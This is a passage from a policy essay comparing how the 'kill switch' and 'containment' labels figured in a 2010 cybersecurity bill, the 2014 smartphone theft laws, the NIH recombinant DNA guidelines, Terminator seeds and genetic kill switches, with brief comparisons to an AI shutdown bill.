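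Neither bill became law, but the label was probably not the main obstacle. It may have cost the first bill some support, and Bloomberg (2011) reported that Representative Mike McCaul, a Republican, thought the bill would have had trouble passing the House. But the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee had approved it by a unanimous voice vote two weeks after McCullagh's article, according to the committee's *Senators Lieberman, Collins, Carper Highlight Privacy, Civil Liberties Protections in Cybersecurity Legislation* (2010). The committee did not formally report the bill until mid-December, when that Congress had only a few weeks left. In 2012 the same senators backed another bill that left out the emergency powers, and it failed too, largely because business groups opposed its security standards.

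Section 706 outlasted all these bills. The campaign against the kill switch helped stop a power that came with time limits and reports to Congress, but left in place an older one with far fewer safeguards. A later bill, the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, as described by Rep. Eshoo's office, tried to require an official report after every order under section 706 and compensation for providers and their customers.

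### Kill switches for stolen phones

In 2013 the same phrase, "kill switch", became a selling point when prosecutors in San Francisco and New York, alarmed by violent phone robberies, began pressing manufacturers to add one to smartphones. It would make a stolen phone useless and so not worth stealing. Minnesota passed the first state law requiring one in May 2014, and California followed in August. Both laws applied to phones made from July 2015.

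Both laws stated their requirements without the metaphor. Minnesota required "antitheft functionality", which the manufacturer could install in advance or offer as a free download. California's SB 962 went further, requiring a "technological solution" that could make a phone's essential features inoperable to anyone but an authorised user. The lock had to survive a factory reset and leave emergency calls working. The phone had to prompt its owner to turn the lock on during setup, and the owner had to be able to reverse it after getting the phone back. A shop that knowingly sold a phone without the lock risked a penalty of $500 to $2,500.

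The lock is reversible, so the duty lacks the permanence that most distinguishes the image of killing. The two states also used one label for noticeably different duties, much as legislators have done with "sandbox".

California's debate shows that the label had little effect on the outcome. The state Senate rejected SB 962 in April 2014 and passed it two weeks later. The name stayed the same, but amendments had removed tablets from the bill and given manufacturers six more months, and Apple and Microsoft had withdrawn their opposition.

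Some opponents raised a fear that had also come up in 2010. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that officials might use the technology to disable phones, for example at a protest. In response, the legislature made any government request to use the lock subject to an existing state law on interrupting communications, which generally requires a court order.

### What happened to phone theft

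In February 2015 officials announced that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York in the year after Apple introduced its Activation Lock in September 2013. In London, smartphone thefts had halved. Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that thieves took 2.1 million phones from Americans in 2014, down from 3.1 million in 2013.

All these declines came before either law took effect, so they are evidence about the technology, not the legal duty. The threat of legislation may have led the companies to act sooner, but Apple had released its lock months before any state acted. The city figures also came from officials who had campaigned for kill switches, and a one-year fall in a survey estimate could partly reflect an unusually high figure the year before.

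An earlier comparison between brands is more informative. In the six months after Apple's lock appeared, robberies of Apple devices in San Francisco fell by 38 per cent, while robberies of Samsung devices rose by 12 per cent. A general fall in crime would not explain that difference. But if some thieves switched from iPhones to Samsung phones, each switch lowered one figure and raised the other, so the gap between the brands overstates how many robberies the lock prevented.

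The gains may not have lasted everywhere. London police recorded about 81,000 stolen phones in 2024, compared with about 29,000 in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. The switch makes a stolen phone worth less, but thieves can still snatch a phone while it is unlocked, sell it for parts or ship it abroad.

### Who holds the switch and what it stops

| | Cybersecurity bill of 2010 | Smartphone laws of 2014 |
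|---|---|---|
| Who used the label | Mostly opponents | Mostly supporters |
| Who would hold the switch | The President and a Homeland Security official | The phone's owner |
| What it would stop | Whatever part of a critical network an order covered | One phone |
| Who would suffer from misuse | Everyone who relied on the network | The phone's owner |
| State of the technology | Doubtful for the internet as a whole | Already on sale from Apple |
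| Outcome | Lapsed | In force since July 2015 |

The first two differences in the design of the switch largely explain why the same word could sound like a threat in 2010 and a protection in 2014. People generally like a switch that they control and that stops a thief, but they like it much less when the government controls it and could cut off their own communications. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection supports this explanation, because the phone lock became controversial once officials might use it.

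But two cases are too few to show why one measure passed and the other failed. A state law on one product is easier to pass than a federal law covering electricity, banking and telecommunications. Phone makers also faced only a small cost for a feature that customers wanted. These advantages would have helped the phone laws whatever they were called.

H.R. 9917 combines features of both cases. A government official could order the shutdown, as in 2010, but the target would be a company's AI system, and the bill's sponsors chose the label themselves. Their choice makes sense while voters picture a dangerous machine. If voters come to see AI models mainly as a service they depend on, opponents could use the label against the bill, as they did with Lieberman's.

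## Comparison with biotechnology policy

In the 1970s, American biologists turned the idea of containment into rules specific enough to design laboratories by. The word was more literal for them than "leash" or "brake" is for AI, because laboratories have physical walls. It became a metaphor when they extended it to the genes of the organisms inside.

### The pause of 1974

The rules concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They then put it into a cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the DNA as it divides. Scientists usually chose *Escherichia coli*. Strains of this species live in the human gut, so a worker who accidentally swallowed some might spread the new genes.

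*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories admitted that the risk was only potential and that they had few data. They also asked for an international conference and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

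Researchers universally observed the pause, the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They could tell whether a planned experiment was on the list, which helped, whereas nobody could make such a check with the threshold in the 2023 letter on AI. The field's small size also helped. Imperiale, a scientist, told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did such work, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread.

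In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk "as closely as possible", and sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying genes for toxins.

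### Matching containment to risk

NIH's guidelines of June 1976 replaced these recommendations with stricter ones. They assigned each permitted experiment with *E. coli* a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice on an open bench, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
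| P2 | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that puts fine droplets into the air |
| P3 | A laboratory separate from public areas, with air flowing inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks and showers, and airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain, K-12, with carriers for the new DNA that are unlikely to spread |
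| EK2 | Further weakened bacteria or carriers, with laboratory tests showing that they rarely survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

The physical containment levels largely followed an existing model. Franz traces the principles of modern laboratory safety to Fort Detrick, where the American biological weapons programme had to protect its staff. Biological containment was newer. A biologist could, for example, alter bacteria so that they needed a nutrient found only in the laboratory, or so that bile salts killed them.

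Physical and biological containment were each meant to serve as a backup for the other. Suppose that bacteria escape in one experiment in 1,000, and that some survive in one escape in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure were independent, bacteria would escape and survive in one experiment in 10 million.

According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), putting mixed fragments of all of a bird's DNA into *E. coli* required P3 and EK2 containment, because nobody knew what the fragments contained. If the researcher first purified one fragment to 99 per cent and had evidence that it carried no harmful genes, either level could drop by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the researcher had isolated bacteria carrying a single fragment and shown that the fragment was harmless, work with those bacteria could continue at P2 and EK1.

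Experiments with primate DNA needed stricter containment because the DNA might include viruses that infect people. They required either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 biological system or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 system. As of January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the work could proceed only in the few P4 laboratories. The Asilomar statement would have allowed the same work in a moderate-risk laboratory with weakened bacteria.

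Researchers could therefore sometimes use less physical containment if they worked with a weakened bacterium. The containment metaphor could plausibly have influenced this rule, which treats the bacterium's weakness as another barrier. But multiplying the small probability that a bacterium escapes by the small probability that it then survives would lead to the same rule without the metaphor.

### Enforcement through grants

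The guidelines governed NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day of their release (NIH 1976), but they were not law. A grant applicant had to estimate the hazards, describe the containment and certify that the right facilities and training existed. The university needed a biohazard committee, and the scientists who reviewed the application also reviewed the hazard estimate. Other federal agencies agreed to require the same of researchers they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

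Grant conditions gave the NIH guidelines force over universities but almost none over private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, but none reached the floor of either house, as Talbot recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. NIH added a voluntary scheme for companies in 1980, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. If a government used grant conditions for frontier AI today, they would leave a similar gap, since the leading developers mostly fund their own research.

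Some local governments went further. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using NIH's existing levels to specify which experiments it meant. The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

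### How the rules relaxed

The Asilomar statement had recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as knowledge improved. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH's revision of December 1978 lowered the required levels for most experiments and exempted some altogether. It also let anyone propose a change, which NIH would publish for comment and its advisory committee would debate in public. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months until at least August 1982, generally loosening them. *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (NIH, 1994) lists the standard K-12 systems under its exemptions.

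Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. That record alone can't show whether the rules had worked or had never been necessary. NIH had better grounds for relaxing them because it also paid for experiments on the risks.

The three-month review cycle may be the part of biotechnology policy most useful for AI legislators to copy. It owes little to the image of containment, since a wall does not suggest a need for regular review.

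### What containment left out

Critics object that the approach defined the problem as accidental escape. The historian Charles Weiner, whom the campaign site GMWatch (2025) quotes, wrote that Asilomar excluded ethical issues and possible abuses and focused on "the means, not the ends". The four non-scientists at the conference also had a narrow task. One of them recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

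The objection is strongest on deliberate misuse. A P4 laboratory contains bacteria, but it does little to stop an authorised researcher from deliberately removing them. The conference statement does not mention weapons. Defenders can reply that a separate international convention banned biological weapons and came into force a month after the conference. The ban on copying toxin genes also blocked some experiments that a weapon maker would have wanted to do, though the organisers adopted it because they feared accidents.

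The statement warned that "serious problems may arise" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and the 1976 guidelines forbade deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA. The guidelines could only ban release, because their containment levels measured how well a laboratory confined an organism and gave no way to assess one intended for release. Later cases involved other harms that the levels did not measure. Around 2000, StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, entered the American food supply. It caused no known widespread harm to health, but companies recalled over 300 products and the price of maize fell by 7 per cent.

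Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is self-regulation by scientists, which protected their autonomy for a while but eventually bred distrust. NIH widened participation in 1978, when it required at least six members of its advisory committee to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment, and at least two members of each local committee to come from outside the institution. These members still worked within guidelines about safety, so the change addressed the complaint about exclusion better than the complaint about scope.

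In an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, one defender writes that the moratorium was unprecedented, "but it worked". That seems right if the aim was to resume research with sensible precautions. The narrow agenda probably also helped make agreement possible, since Congress was free to consider any issue and passed no legislation. The wider questions remained, and the 2025 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary covered biological weapons and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

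The word "containment" probably did not cause the narrow agenda. The 1974 letter did not use the word, yet it already described the danger as unintended spread. Its signatories were laboratory scientists worried about laboratory accidents, for which containment was the standard remedy. At most, the metaphor helped preserve the agenda they had set.

### Terminator seeds

On 3 March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, received a patent called "Control of plant gene expression". One use of the technique is to produce a crop whose seeds will not grow. The plant carries a gene that kills the embryo, but a piece of DNA in front of the gene keeps it switched off, so the company can multiply its seed normally. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical such as the antibiotic tetracycline, which causes the seed to make an enzyme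 that cuts out the blocking DNA. The farmer's crop grows as usual, but the lethal gene becomes active when the new seeds are nearly ripe, so the farmer can sell the harvest but cannot grow another crop from it.

Within weeks, the campaign group RAFI, now the ETC Group, named the invention "Terminator technology" in *Terminator Technology Targets Farmers*, and the name stuck. It came from opponents, as did the label "internet kill switch".

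The same device could also limit the spread of engineered genes, since a stray seed from the crop would not produce another generation. The patent mentions this advantage. But RAFI's description of the seeds as a threat to farmers was consistent with the inventors' purpose. ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998) quotes a department spokesman as saying that the goal was "to increase the value of proprietary seed owned by US seed companies". RAFI estimated that up to 1.4 billion poor farmers relied on seed that they or their neighbours had saved. Farmers could have refused to buy the new seed only while somebody still sold ordinary seed.

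Sterility could also harm people who never bought the seed. Pollen from the crop might carry the lethal gene into a neighbour's field and spoil some of the neighbour's seed. Containment would work, because the gene would spread no further, but the neighbour would lose the seed. A paper for the Convention on Biological Diversity records that the CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, cited unintended spread through pollen among its reasons for adopting a statement on "terminator gene technology" in October 1998.

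That paper used a blander name, "genetic use restriction technologies", and so did the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity when they met in Nairobi in May 2000. Their *Decision COP V/5* recommends that governments approve no field tests until scientific data can justify them. It recommends against commercial use until open assessments have covered ecological and socio-economic effects, food security and health. These conditions include the social questions that the NIH levels left out. The decision also asks for studies of whether the technique could usefully limit gene flow.

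Campaigners call this a "de facto moratorium", although RAFI complained in 2000 that it fell short of the ban most countries wanted. ETC Group (2000) blamed a minority of northern delegates. It is a recommendation without penalties, and the United States is not a party to the treaty. Members reaffirmed it at their next conference and kept it in 2006, as GMWatch's *COP8 keeps de facto moratorium on Terminator* (2006) reported. The convention's website still marks the paragraph as active, and nobody has brought the seeds to market.

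The label probably helped to get the subject onto the agenda so quickly, but the decision's wording shows no sign of it. The decision was also not the only reason the seeds stayed off the market. Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, had publicly promised in 1999 not to sell them. By 2003 some in the industry were presenting sterile seed as a safety measure. An ETC Group campaigner quoted in GMWatch's *Terminator technology and exorcist technology* called this "greenwashing". The technology's backers had first advertised it as a way to protect sales, so a better name could not easily repair its reputation.

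### Genetic kill switches

Bioengineers have since adopted the term "kill switch" for DNA that makes a microbe die in the wrong surroundings. In 2016 Chan, Collins and colleagues described two, "Deadman" and "Passcode". Bacteria with the Deadman switch destroy themselves when they stop receiving a particular chemical. The name comes from the control that stops a train when the driver lets go. Bacteria with the Passcode switch need a set combination of chemicals to survive. Unlike the switches in AI bills, these work without anyone having to notice an escape and activate them.

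Researchers usually measure a kill switch's reliability by escape frequency, the share of microbes that survive when the switch should kill them. Even if only one cell in 100 million escapes, a litre of dense culture, which holds about a trillion cells, will leave about 10,000 survivors. These may well be mutants with a broken switch, which their descendants inherit. Rottinghaus and colleagues therefore built a switch with backup parts, and in 2022 tests it efficiently killed the bacteria in the guts of mice.

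The most reliable kill switch design is hard to identify because laboratories use different test conditions and detection limits, and few have tested their switches in soil or water. Even if a switch kills the cell, an engineered gene might outlast it, because bacteria can absorb loose DNA from their surroundings. Similarly, a downloaded copy of an AI model remains usable after the developer shuts down its own copy.

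American regulators let biological safeguards such as kill switches replace other controls only to a small extent. In laboratories, the NIH guidelines still allow certain weakened organisms to replace some physical containment, but the list is short, and anyone who wants to add to it must submit detailed data under *Appendix I. Biological Containment*. Deliberate release needs the approval of the relevant federal agency, with or without a kill switch. The agencies have set little precedent for how much weight to give a kill switch, and approved products mostly rely on older methods such as distance between fields. A company that builds in a kill switch therefore pays for a feature that may not exempt it from any other requirement.
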